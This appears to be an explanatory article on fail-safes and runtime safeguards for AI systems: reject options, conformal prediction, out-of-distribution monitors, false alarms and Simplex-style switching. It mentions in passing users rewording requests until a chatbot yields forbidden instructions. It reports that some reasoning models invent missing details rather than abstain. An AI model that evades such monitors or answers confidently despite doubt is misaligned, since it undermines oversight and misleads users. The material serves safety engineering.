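# Fail-Safe Mechanisms and Operational Safeguards as Risk Controls for AI Systems

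## What fail-safes and operational safeguards are

A fail-safe is a design feature that brings a system to a safe state when a fault or unexpected condition occurs. An operational safeguard is a measure that people or software apply while the system is in use, such as a permission limit, a human approval step, an alarm or a shutdown procedure. Some writers call this an "operational countermeasure". Both are much older than artificial intelligence (AI), and railways are one of the clearest early examples.

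In the first air brakes, a compressor on the locomotive pushed air down a pipe to the cars, and the pressure engaged the brakes, so the brakes failed if the pipe broke. George Westinghouse's automatic brake, which ASME's *#273 Westinghouse Automatic Air Brake* dates to 1869 and 1872, reversed this. Each car has its own reservoir of compressed air and a valve. While the pipe holds its pressure, the brakes stay off. When the pressure drops, the valve lets air from the reservoir into the brake cylinder, which presses the shoes against the wheels. If a hose tears or the cars separate, the train stops. The driver also brakes by letting air out of the pipe, so every routine stop exercises the emergency mechanism.

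### Hazard, risk and the safe state

Most of the vocabulary comes from machine safety. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), the basic international standard for designing machines, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability and severity of that harm. A spinning blade is a hazard even in an empty room, but the risk depends on who comes near it and how badly it would injure them. A risk control is any measure that reduces either the probability or the severity, so fail-safes and operational safeguards are both risk controls.

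Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the controls are in place. ISO distinguishes the risk that remains after the designer's measures from the risk that remains after the user has added training, supervision and further guards. This distinction applies fairly well to AI, since the company that trains a model is often not the one that deploys it, and can vouch only for its own controls. The machinery standard defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, and leaves out damage to property and the environment. That definition is too narrow for an AI system that can, for example, empty a bank account.

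A safe state is a condition in which the system poses no unacceptable hazard. Many machines are safe when they stop, but an aircraft in flight is not, nor is a surgical robot with its instruments inside a patient. Some systems are therefore designed to keep performing an essential function after a fault, and engineers call these fail-operational. For surgical robots, *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) lists three options when something goes wrong: finishing the operation by non-robotic means, postponing it, or restarting the system. Which of these is safe depends on how far the operation has progressed.

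The difference between a built-in fail-safe and an operational safeguard is easiest to see when both fail. On the night of 5 July 2013, a locomotive engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope about seven miles from the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054*, the engineer set seven hand brakes, left the locomotives' separate air brake on and released the automatic brake. The railway's instructions required at least nine hand brakes for a train of that length, and a test that the hand brakes would hold by themselves. The engineer ran the test with the locomotive air brake still applied, so a pass showed very little. The lead locomotive then caught fire, and firefighters shut it down, following railway instructions. This stopped the compressor that supplied the air brakes.

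Air began to leak out at about one pound per square inch (psi) per minute. The automatic brake, which is built to stop a train that loses its air, did not apply because the leak was too slow to create the pressure difference that triggers its valves. Investigators got the same result with a similar train. About an hour after the shutdown, the train rolled away, reached 65 mph and derailed in the town, killing 47 people.

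The locomotive brake and the automatic brake drew their air from the same supply, so a loss of air could disable both. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at the same time. Because such failures can happen, nobody can simply multiply the failure probabilities of two safeguards together. The hand brakes needed no air, but they depended on a person following a procedure while working alone late in the evening.

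### The order of preference

Safety engineers rank controls. For machinery, ISO's order is first to change the design to remove or reduce the hazard, then to add guards and protective devices against what is left, and finally to give people instructions and warnings. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision, still covers all three kinds of measure. An earlier edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2003), gives the reason for the order: measures inherent in the machine are likely to keep working, whereas experience shows that even good guards may fail or people may bypass them, and that people may not follow instructions.

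In *Safe Design* (2006), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes the first step as preferring to exclude a hazard rather than enclose it. An enclosed hazard is still present if the enclosure fails. For example, fireproof material is better than flammable material that someone must keep cool, and a low-pressure reaction is better than a high-pressure one in a strong vessel.

Chemical engineers divide the middle step in two. Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, goes through the result with a lawn mower:

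- **Inherent:** a string trimmer has no sharp, fast-spinning blade at all.
- **Passive:** the metal deck over a mower's blade keeps feet out simply by being there. It has no sensor and no moving part.
- **Active:** a dead man's switch disengages the blade when the operator lets go of the handle.
- **Procedural:** the operator learns to wear steel-toed shoes.

Each safeguard further down the list depends on more things going right when it is needed. The deck only has to be there, but the switch has to work, and someone has to be wearing the shoes.

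Hendershot says the order usually holds. A design is inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard. Replacing a flammable, toxic solvent with carbon dioxide removes the fire risk, but the process then needs high temperature and pressure, which are also hazards. Chlorofluorocarbon refrigerants came into use in the 1930s as a safe substitute for toxic and flammable ones, and people discovered the environmental damage only decades later. The order is a good guide to where to look first, but designers still need to check what hazards each change introduces.

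### Four strategies, and what they become in machine learning

Safety measures can also be grouped by how they protect against what is not known. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 principles from the safety literature and grouped them into four strategies: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe failure and procedural safeguards. They argued that distinguishing risk from uncertainty makes these methods easier to understand. Risk means the probabilities are known, as in roulette, while uncertainty means they are unknown, and sometimes the possible outcomes are too.

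Machine learning mostly deals with the first. The usual training method picks the model with the lowest average error on a set of examples. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) accepted that this is enough for some applications but argued that it is incomplete where safety is at stake. He then applied the four strategies to learned systems. The later paper with Alemzadeh gives the details.

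*Inherently safe design* for an airship means not filling it with hydrogen. For a learned model, Varshney and Alemzadeh propose using models that people can read and dropping input variables with no causal link to the outcome. In one IBM project to predict which employees would resign, a readable model made it clear that some of its predictions rested on contract terms that tied staff to the firm for a fixed period after IBM bought their company. That pattern was real in the past data but would not have held in future. Explaining an unreadable model's decision afterwards does not count as inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule that made the decision. Of the strategies, this one has transferred least well to large neural networks, because nobody can read their decision rules directly.

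*Safety reserves* are the extra strength in a bridge built to carry twice its maximum load. The counterpart in machine learning takes a little notation. Let θ stand for whatever is unknown about the conditions of use, R(h, θ) for the expected loss of a model h under those conditions, and R\*(θ) for the loss of the best model one could have built knowing θ. A designer then chooses the h that keeps the worst case small, either as a ratio or as a difference:

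- safety factor: minimise, over h, the largest value of R(h, θ) / R\*(θ)
- safety margin: minimise, over h, the largest value of R(h, θ) − R\*(θ)

Suppose a camera system misreads 3% of images in fog, where the best possible system would misread 1%. The ratio is 3 and the difference is two percentage points, and if fog is the worst condition, those are the numbers to reduce. However, the worst condition is chosen only from those that someone thought to include. A bridge's safety factor depends less on such foresight. Hansson lists five things it compensates for, and the last three are imperfect theory, unknown failure mechanisms and human error, including errors in the calculation itself. Extra steel helps against all of these, even when nobody has identified the specific problem.

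*Safe failure* covers electrical fuses, boiler valves and dead man's switches. The standard version in machine learning is the reject option, in which a model that is not confident gives no answer and a person takes the case. The difficulty is determining when the model should not be confident. Models usually treat cases near the boundary between two categories as doubtful, which works where training examples are plentiful but not where there are none. For example, the IBM data might contain a single employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without promotion. That employee's distance from the boundary would be almost meaningless, and Varshney and Alemzadeh would send every such case to a person.

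*Procedural safeguards* are audits, training and posted warnings. For machine learning, the two authors add interfaces that help non-specialists avoid mistakes when setting up data and tests, and public data that outsiders can inspect.

An earlier list by Hansson includes multiple independent barriers as a separate item, and he uses the Titanic to defend them. The hull had sixteen watertight compartments, four of which could flood without danger, but the ship carried lifeboats for only about half the people on board. If a convincing calculation put a new ship's chance of sinking so low that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars per life saved, Hansson thinks a good engineer should still fit them, because the calculation may be wrong. This seems right, but the same argument would justify a third set of lifeboats, so it doesn't establish how many barriers are enough.

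### Controls outside the model and inside it

Discussions of AI often call all such measures "guardrails". The University of York's *New white paper* (2024) introduces a study of the term and suggests that the usual understanding of it may be too simple, especially for general-purpose models. The word covers both controls on a system's visible behaviour and controls inside the model, and the two work differently. Guardrails could apply, for example, to a drone that may stall or a system that recommends drug doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

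A fixed-wing drone stalls when its wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. A control on visible behaviour can monitor the airspeed and the angle and override the learned controller before the drone stalls, regardless of how the controller arrived at its command. A control inside the model changes the controller itself, for instance by penalising near-stall flight during training, so that it rarely issues dangerous commands.

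In sepsis dosing, an outside check can block any dose above a fixed limit, or any sudden jump from the last dose, and pass the case to a doctor. But a dose well within the limits can still be wrong for the patient, and a simple check can't detect the error. That strengthens the case for building safety into the learned system, as Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) did in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*.

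Most controls inside the model do not count as inherently safe design, the most preferred type of risk control. Training that makes a bad output less frequent lowers the risk but does not remove the hazard. Removing the hazard would mean taking away the model's ability to cause the harm. For example, a dosing tool with no connection to the infusion pump cannot change a dose, however badly it was trained.

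### Why learned systems are harder to protect

Developers train AI systems on examples largely because nobody can write down everything that counts as a pedestrian or a harmful answer. A monitor for such a system therefore has no complete specification to check against, whereas a boiler's designer can specify the pressure at which the valve must open. The monitor can test for particular known dangers, like the drone's angle, but it can only estimate whether anything else is dangerous.

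Engineers have failure records for steel and valves, but they also know little about how a learned system will fail. Where a model has no training data, its behaviour depends on assumptions built into the learning method, and there are often too many possible situations for testing to cover even sparsely. Varshney and Alemzadeh add that a model with the lowest possible expected error can still do much worse on the small number of cases it actually meets. Learned systems have one advantage over toys or factories because their designers must write down a loss function, a numerical measure of how bad a result is, but this helps only if the measure tracks real harm.

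Safeguards also have to account for how people behave. ISO asks designers to allow for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning readily predictable behaviour such as reaching past a guard to clear a jam. Someone who wants a chatbot to produce forbidden instructions, by contrast, can reword the request a hundred times and then publish the wording that worked, which may work on every copy of the model. Such failures are not random, so the failure rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to them. Even well-meaning users adjust their behaviour to safeguards. Hansson cites research in which drivers with better brakes drove faster or braked later.

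For these reasons, engineers often try to trust learned components as little as possible and surround them with simpler parts that they can analyse by conventional means.

### A standard for fail-safe design, and the chain behind it

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE, 2024) published IEEE 7009-2024, a standard for fail-safe design, on 5 July 2024. It sets a baseline of methods and tools for developing, implementing and using fail-safe mechanisms in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, and is intended for developers, users and regulators. According to StandICT.eu, it includes ways to test and certify how safely a system fails, with grades from weak to strong, and advice on improving poor results. Wallace, who chairs the working group, calls it a requirement-based framework in *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* and notes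 that anyone can obtain it free of charge. A follow-on project, IEEE's *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, was approved in November 2024. It is closer to operational safeguards because it deals with interventions when a system already in operation behaves anomalously. The EU's AI Act also mentions fail-safe plans as one way to make a high-risk system robust.

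The active mechanisms go by different names but follow the same four steps: detect a dangerous condition, decide that it calls for a response, act, and reach a safe state. In Hendershot's example, a switch detects that the liquid in a storage tank is too high, and the control closes the feed valve and stops the pump before the tank overflows. In AI systems, a monitor usually detects the condition and decides whether to respond, and a fallback (a simpler controller, a weaker model or a person) takes over when the monitor acts.

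The chain can fail at any step. At Lac-Mégantic, detection failed. The first car air bags detected collisions well enough, but they also inflated in minor ones, with enough force to injure and sometimes kill small adults and children who would otherwise have escaped serious harm. Later designs used less energy.

The time available for a decision also limits the choice of mechanism. Passing a doubtful case to a person works for a loan application, where a day's delay does little harm. Varshney and Alemzadeh conclude that when a system has only milliseconds to act, only something like a dead man's switch will work.

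## Detecting inputs the system was not built for

Before a fallback can take over from a learned system, a monitor has to estimate whether the system should act. It can use the model's confidence, the distance between the input and the training data, or the disagreement between several models. Someone then chooses a threshold for that measure, and the system does not act when an input falls on the wrong side of it.

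### Confidence thresholds and Chow's rule

A classifier normally gives a probability to each possible answer. A skin-lesion model might give 85% to a harmless mole, 10% to melanoma and 5% to everything else. With the reject option, the case goes to a person if the top probability is below a threshold. Chow worked out where to set that threshold in 1970.

Let the penalty be 0 for a correct answer, 1 for an error and d for a rejection (declining to answer). Let p be the probability of the most likely class.

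- If the system answers, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is 1 − p.
- If it declines, the cost is d.

The system should decline to answer when p, the probability that its answer is correct, is below 1 − d, where d is the cost of declining as a fraction of the cost of a wrong answer. Below that threshold, declining has the lower expected cost. If a doctor's review costs a twentieth as much as a wrong diagnosis, d is 0.05 and the threshold is 95%. If the review costs a fifth as much, the threshold drops to 80%. A mole diagnosis with p between 80% and 95% would therefore go to the doctor in the first case and stand in the second. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost of declining vary from case to case, which is more realistic because a specialist is easier to reach at noon than at midnight.

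The rule depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. With d = 0.2, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. But the model's estimate must still fall on the correct side. Chow assumed that the probabilities were completely known, which they never are in real problems. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Fumera and colleagues later found that the rule performs badly when the estimates are well off, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. The simple version also treats all errors alike, though missing a melanoma is much worse than ordering an unnecessary biopsy.

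A stricter threshold lowers the error rate on the cases the system answers, but the system answers fewer cases. Suppose a model receives 1,000 cases. It assigns its answer a 99% probability of being correct in 600 of them, 90% in 300 and 60% in 100, and these probabilities are accurate.

| Threshold | Cases answered | Errors | Error rate on answered cases | Total cost if d = 0.2 | Total cost if d = 0.05 |
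|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 76 | 7.6% | 76 | 76 |
| 80% | 900 | 36 | 4.0% | 56 | 41 |
| 95% | 600 | 6 | 1.0% | 86 | 26 |

Chow's rule picks the row with the lowest value in each cost column. An error rate means little without the share of cases it covers. The stricter system has an error rate of 1% rather than 4%, but it leaves 400 cases for someone else to handle.

### The conformal guarantee

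Since a model's stated probabilities may be wrong, some systems use a method called conformal prediction, which corrects for this with fresh data. It outputs a set of possible answers instead of one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Set aside n labelled cases that the model did not see in training, say 500. These are the calibration data.
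2. Score each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
3. Choose a tolerated error rate α. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q. For n = 500 and α = 0.1, it is the 451st.
4. For a new case, include every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

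The true answer then lies in the predicted set with probability at least 1 − α. If the new case comes from the same distribution as the calibration data, its score is equally likely to take any of the 501 places when ranked with the 500 calibration scores. The chance that it falls in the first 451 is 451/501, just over 90%. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but a bad model produces large sets, and a monitor can treat a large set as a reason to hand the case over.

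The argument requires the new case to be equally likely to take any place. If a hospital buys a different scanner and the model becomes less sure of the true answers, the new scores tend to be higher, and more than 10% of them land above q. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, trained tumour detectors on tissue images from three medical centres and tested them on images from two others. The guarantee held on new images from the first three centres but failed at the other two. It also failed when they kept the same centres but changed the proportion of tumours. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new centres restored it, but a hospital would have to collect and label those images first.

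*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) used the COVID-19 pandemic as a harsher test, with eight tasks from a supply-chain dataset. Lee trained the models on records from before February 2020, calibrated them on records from February to July, and tested them on later records. The predicted sets were supposed to contain the true answer 90% of the time. They did so only 12% to 22% of the time on three tasks, and 99.9% of the time on another. At least two of the failing models relied most on a document number, and almost none of the numbers in the later records had appeared in training. In the worst cases the sets also got smaller, so a monitor that watches for large sets would not have detected the failure.

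Lee also ran standard statistical tests for changes in the data. The tests flagged all eight tasks, and the size of the change they measured had almost no relation to how badly the guarantee failed. An adaptive method, which widens the sets as errors occur, restored most of the lost coverage. But for one task with 459 possible answers, the sets then included at least 74% of them, too many to be of much use.

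Even when the data do not change, the guarantee holds only on average across all cases. In a skin-lesion test by Mehrtens and colleagues, the prediction sets met the overall target but missed melanoma too often, which better results on ordinary moles offset in the average. The guarantee also does not cover the accuracy of sets that contain a single answer. For a yes-or-no question, a method could meet a 90% target by returning both answers nine times in ten and a single wrong answer the rest of the time.

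To choose which cases a system should answer, Mehrtens and colleagues recommend setting a confidence threshold with a statistical guarantee of accuracy on the answered cases. This takes a lot of data because few calibration cases pass a strict threshold, and accuracy must be estimated from those. With 1,000 tissue images, declining more than about 40% of cases did not further raise the accuracy they could guarantee.

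### Inputs unlike the training data

Researchers call an input that comes from a different source than the training data "out-of-distribution". *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 works on monitoring deployed models. It distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the relation between inputs and correct answers changes. A detector that checks only inputs cannot detect concept drift. For example, if a bank tightens its lending rules, the applications look the same but the right decisions are different.

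Low confidence is an unreliable sign that an input is unfamiliar. A model trained to tell cats from dogs has learned only the features that separate the two, and an aeroplane may have some of those features, so the model may confidently label it a cat or a dog. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that confidence measures how sure a model is about which known label to give, not whether any known label applies. They tested 14 image models with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, confidence-based scores also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images.

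Another approach calculates how far the model's internal representation of an input, a long list of numbers, lies from the average for each known class. This fails when the model has never learned the features needed to tell unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs, and its representations of the dogs fell among those of the cats. The distance method scored 0.537 on the usual measure, which is the probability that a detector rates a random unfamiliar input as more unusual than a random familiar one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

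Adding an "anything else" class works only if the designers can guess what the other inputs will look like. Li and colleagues trained a model on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of other things. It recognised bottles and cans as other things, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Detection improved slowly with larger models and more data, and the best detectors still made errors caused by missing features.

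A reasonable objection to this line of research is that an unfamiliar input matters only if the model gets it wrong. Models often handle new cases correctly and also fail on ordinary ones. Li and colleagues note that users may prefer a model that copes with a noisy image to one that only flags it. The benchmarks can also mislead. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one widely used test had included a class from the training data among its "unfamiliar" inputs. Correcting this raised a detector's score from 0.326, which is worse than chance, to 0.911.

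### Disagreement between models

Developers can also train several models from different random starting points and treat disagreement as a warning. This separates two situations that look the same in the averaged output. If two models each give 50% to "cat" and 50% to "dog", the picture is probably ambiguous. If one is certain of "cat" and the other of "dog", the average is again 50–50, but now the training data have failed to settle the question. In terms of entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

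total uncertainty = average uncertainty of the individual models + disagreement between them

When two answers are equally likely, the total uncertainty is one bit in both situations, but it comes entirely from ambiguity in the first and entirely from disagreement in the second.

Models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so they may not disagree when an input is unfamiliar. This is a common-cause failure, as at Lac-Mégantic. Li and colleagues add that disagreement shrinks as the training data grow, even on inputs the data do not cover, so the warning weakens as the models get better at their normal work. Mehrtens and colleagues cite comparisons in which more elaborate methods, including groups of models, did not consistently beat the confidence of a single network. Disagreement is probably most useful between models that differ in their data or sensors, but those models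 cost more to build.

### Three monitors on a runway detector

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of several kinds of check, placed in series around a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One compares the aircraft's position and angle with the operating limits. Another measures brightness, colour saturation and two other properties of the image, and rejects values that were rare in training. The last examines the model's internal signals and rejects patterns unlike those that accompanied correct detections. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. Figures in the table are shares of the whole test set, except those in the last column.

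| Monitor | Errors let through | Correct results rejected | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating limits | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal signals | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors cut the errors that got through by about half, but they also rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% at random would have left errors on about 12% of all images, so most of the improvement came from the system answering less often. The error rate on accepted images, calculated from the other figures, barely changed. The check on internal signals was the most selective.

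The ranking changed when Dario and colleagues degraded the images. With mild random noise, the model was wrong on 31.9% of them. The check on image properties caught all of these errors, but only by rejecting practically every image, including the 68% the model had handled correctly. The check on internal signals caught about one error in eight. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors of this kind still reject too much for safety-critical systems, which seems right, at least for the simple versions they tested.

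### Rare hazards and false alarms

False alarms become a much bigger problem when hazards are rare. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is hazardous, and a detector catches 99% of the hazardous inputs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. In a million inputs:

- 100 are hazardous, and the detector flags 99 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the detector flags 9,999 of them.

That makes 10,098 alarms, of which 99 are real, or about 1 in 100. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) works through the same numbers for a medical test and notes that the result often surprises people. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of ignoring how rare a condition is when judging what a positive result means.

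A detector that caught every hazard would add only one real alarm to the 99, but cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.01% would make about half of all alarms real. Axelsson applied the same reasoning to software that looks for break-ins on a small computer network with a million log records and two attacks a day. Even if the software caught every attack, it could wrongly flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

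If a vehicle's camera takes ten pictures a second, a 1% false alarm rate means 360 false alarms an hour. If each one stops the vehicle, the operator keeps losing time and money, and almost never sees the accident that the detector exists to prevent. The operator may understandably switch the detector off or raise its threshold until the alarms stop. *Intrusion Detection*, a set of University of Texas lecture slides, lists two outcomes of false alarms, which are that people disable the system or ignore it. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. A burglar can exploit this, because guards who are used to false alarms react more slowly to a real one.

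A detector helps only if someone acts on its alarms, so its 99% detection rate has to be multiplied by the chance that someone responds. That chance also depends on how staff handle alarms in general. Alarms can be worth checking even when few are real. By the same arithmetic as Chow's rule, an alarm that is real 1 time in 100 is worth checking if the check costs less than a hundredth of the harm it would prevent. Designers can also pass flagged inputs to a second, slower detector. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about half of the remaining alarms would be real. Independence is hard to get, for the reason given above about models that share training data.

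### Language models that abstain

For a language model, the input may be a question that has no answer, or one that leaves out something essential. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, give the example of someone who asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without mentioning the dog's weight. A good response asks for the weight or says that the dose depends on it. (Declining a request because it is harmful is a separate problem, for which developers usually add dedicated classifiers.)

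Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench from 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and tested 20 models on it. A smaller language model judged whether each response abstained, agreeing with human labels 88% of the time. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than small ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it, often inventing the missing information. Some responses expressed doubt in the reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. The models tested in AbstentionBench, such as GPT-4o and o1, are well behind current ones, so the scores are out of date.

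The likely cause is the reward used in training. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess never earns less than "I don't know". *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives abstention a reward c between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p for answering and c for abstaining, so the model should abstain when p is below c. This is Chow's rule with c = 1 − d.

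In practice the simple version often broke down. In a maze task with c = 0.4, the program soon learned to take the safe exit every time and stopped trying to solve the maze. Once it almost always abstained, it produced almost no successes to learn from. Arora and colleagues therefore trained on a different objective:

(1 − c) × log(probability of success) + c × log(1 − probability of error)

The first term falls without limit as the number of successes approaches zero, which keeps pushing the model to attempt the task. A small model with four billion parameters was trained on mathematics problems at five levels of caution, each with its own instruction in the prompt. On AIME, a difficult American school competition, the error rate fell from 79.1% at the least cautious level to 8.9% at the most cautious, while the success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

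This large improvement came almost entirely from withholding wrong answers. However, the boldest version solved at most 21% of the problems, so the cautious one solved at most 18%, and at least a third of the answers it gave were still wrong. A model that followed Chow's rule exactly at c = 0.8 would get no more than a fifth of its answers wrong. Part of the gap may come from the objective, which is less strict than the rule. For a problem the model solves one time in ten, the objective is highest when the model still answers about 22% of the time.

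The training partly carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, the model scored 0.677 at its most cautious setting on a combined measure of abstaining when it should and not otherwise, compared with 0.590 for a standard model of the same size. In Minesweeper, where one wrong move ends the game, rewarding safe play cut errors from 17.0% to 6.0% and raised the success rate from 67.4% to 77.4%, perhaps because cautious moves left the model in better positions. Arora and colleagues did not test coding agents or long tasks, where a safe way to stop is harder to define than "I don't know". Because this control is inside the model, whatever causes the model to misjudge a problem can also cause it to misjudge whether to answer.

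## Switching to a simpler, verified controller

A control outside the model can avoid this weakness if engineers can check the control without understanding the model. In 2001 Lui Sha described one way to build such a control, the Simplex architecture. It combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple verified controller, and a monitor that switches to the simple one when the system nears an unsafe state. A verified controller is one that engineers have shown, by proof or thorough analysis, to meet its requirements. Crenshaw (2008), a thesis Sha supervised, describes the aim as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. Engineers also call the approach runtime assurance, because the monitor checks the system while it runs.

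*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting a list. Suppose a programmer has proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove it for a fast one. The surrounding software lets the fast program rearrange the items, but not add, delete or change any. When the fast program finishes, a short check goes through the list once to confirm that it is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, however the fast program works, and would be even if a person sorting by hand took its place.

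Vehicles rarely allow such a direct check, because nobody can say whether a given steering command is correct. The system can instead check whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. If it could, the command goes through, even if it is a poor one. The Boeing 777 works roughly this way. Its normal flight controller is complex and optimised for a wide range of conditions, while its secondary controller uses rules from the older 747 that have more than 25 years of service. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can stabilise.

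### The safe set and the switching rule

A system's state is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, such as a car's position and speed. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish two sets of states:

- **The constraint set** contains every state that breaks no safety rule at that moment. A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 mph belongs to it, because the car has not yet hit the wall.
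- **The safe set** is smaller. It contains the states from which the simple controller can keep the system inside the constraint set from then on. The car near the wall is outside it, because no brakes could stop the car in time.

The safe set depends on the fallback controller. A simple controller that can brake and steer around an obstacle can recover from more states than one that can only brake.

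Control must switch before the system leaves the safe set, because afterwards the simple controller may be unable to prevent the accident. The monitor therefore has to look ahead. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule in this form, where x is the current state:

command sent = the main controller's command, if the state it would produce one step after x is in the safe set; otherwise, the simple controller's command

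If the system starts inside the safe set, it stays there. At each step, either the monitor has confirmed that the next state is in the set, or the simple controller takes over and keeps the system in the set, as the definition requires.

Engineers can calculate the safe set in advance, but this becomes very hard for complicated systems. The alternative is to simulate the fallback manoeuvre during operation. The monitor checks that the simulated path breaks no safety rule and ends in a state that the system can hold indefinitely. A car can stand still, for example, and a fixed-wing aircraft can fly in a circle. Simulation handles changing surroundings better, but its predictions become less accurate further into the future.

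### A braking example

Suppose the fallback is to brake in a straight line, and a stationary obstacle lies ahead. A car with speed v, reaction time t and braking deceleration a needs this distance to stop:

v·t + v²/(2a)

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car travels 6 m before the brakes act and 33.3 m afterwards, about 39 m in total. The safe set at this speed therefore contains only positions at least 39 m from the obstacle.

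A monitor that switched at exactly 39 m would sometimes be too late. If it checks ten times a second, the car could be 39.4 m away at one check and 37.4 m away at the next. The learned controller might also accelerate between checks, and the distance sensor might be wrong. Each row below adds one allowance to the row above.

| Allowance | Distance at which to switch |
|---|---|
| Reaction time and braking only | 39.3 m |
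| 0.1 s between checks | 41.3 m |
| Acceleration of 3 m/s² between checks | 42.4 m |
| Distance reading up to 0.5 m too long | 42.9 m |
| Wet road, braking at only 4 m/s² | 60.1 m |

The delays and the sensor error together add less than 4 m, but the wet road adds 17 m. If the monitor assumes a dry road when the road is wet, even a verified switch will act too late. If it always assumes a wet road, the car will brake for many obstacles that it could have approached safely.

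### What engineers no longer have to verify

The argument that the system stays in the safe set does not depend on how the main controller works, so engineers need to verify only the monitor, the switch and the simple controller. They don't have to repeat that work when someone retrains the main controller or replaces it with a larger one. This makes the approach especially useful for neural networks, which nobody can verify at the size that driving requires. The main controller can even be a person, as in Sha's example of a patient who presses a button for more painkiller after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does.

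A runtime assurance system on the F-16 fighter, called Auto GCAS, applies the same principle. It repeatedly simulates a single recovery manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up, and compares the predicted path with a terrain map. In May 2016, less than two years after the Air Force introduced the system, a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds, while the instructor called over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS then carried out the manoeuvre, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

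For the architecture to work, Sha requires engineers to verify three properties:

- **Protection:** faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the switch.
- **Timeliness:** the simple controller always runs within its time limits.
- **Fault tolerance:** the simple controller works correctly despite every fault that the designers have assumed possible.

The last property covers only the faults that the designers listed. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it. A poor main controller triggers the fallback more often, and each use is another chance for the fallback to fail.

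Unnecessary switching can also cause problems. The developers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements as "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions", in that order. Preventing collisions came last because the system could not prevent any if pilots switched it off, and one pilot said a single false pull-up would probably make pilots do so. The developers had test pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. Based on these flights, they set a limit of 1.5 seconds before recovery becomes impossible. Pilots should not consider the system a nuisance if it acts later than that. The system also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when a part it depends on has failed.

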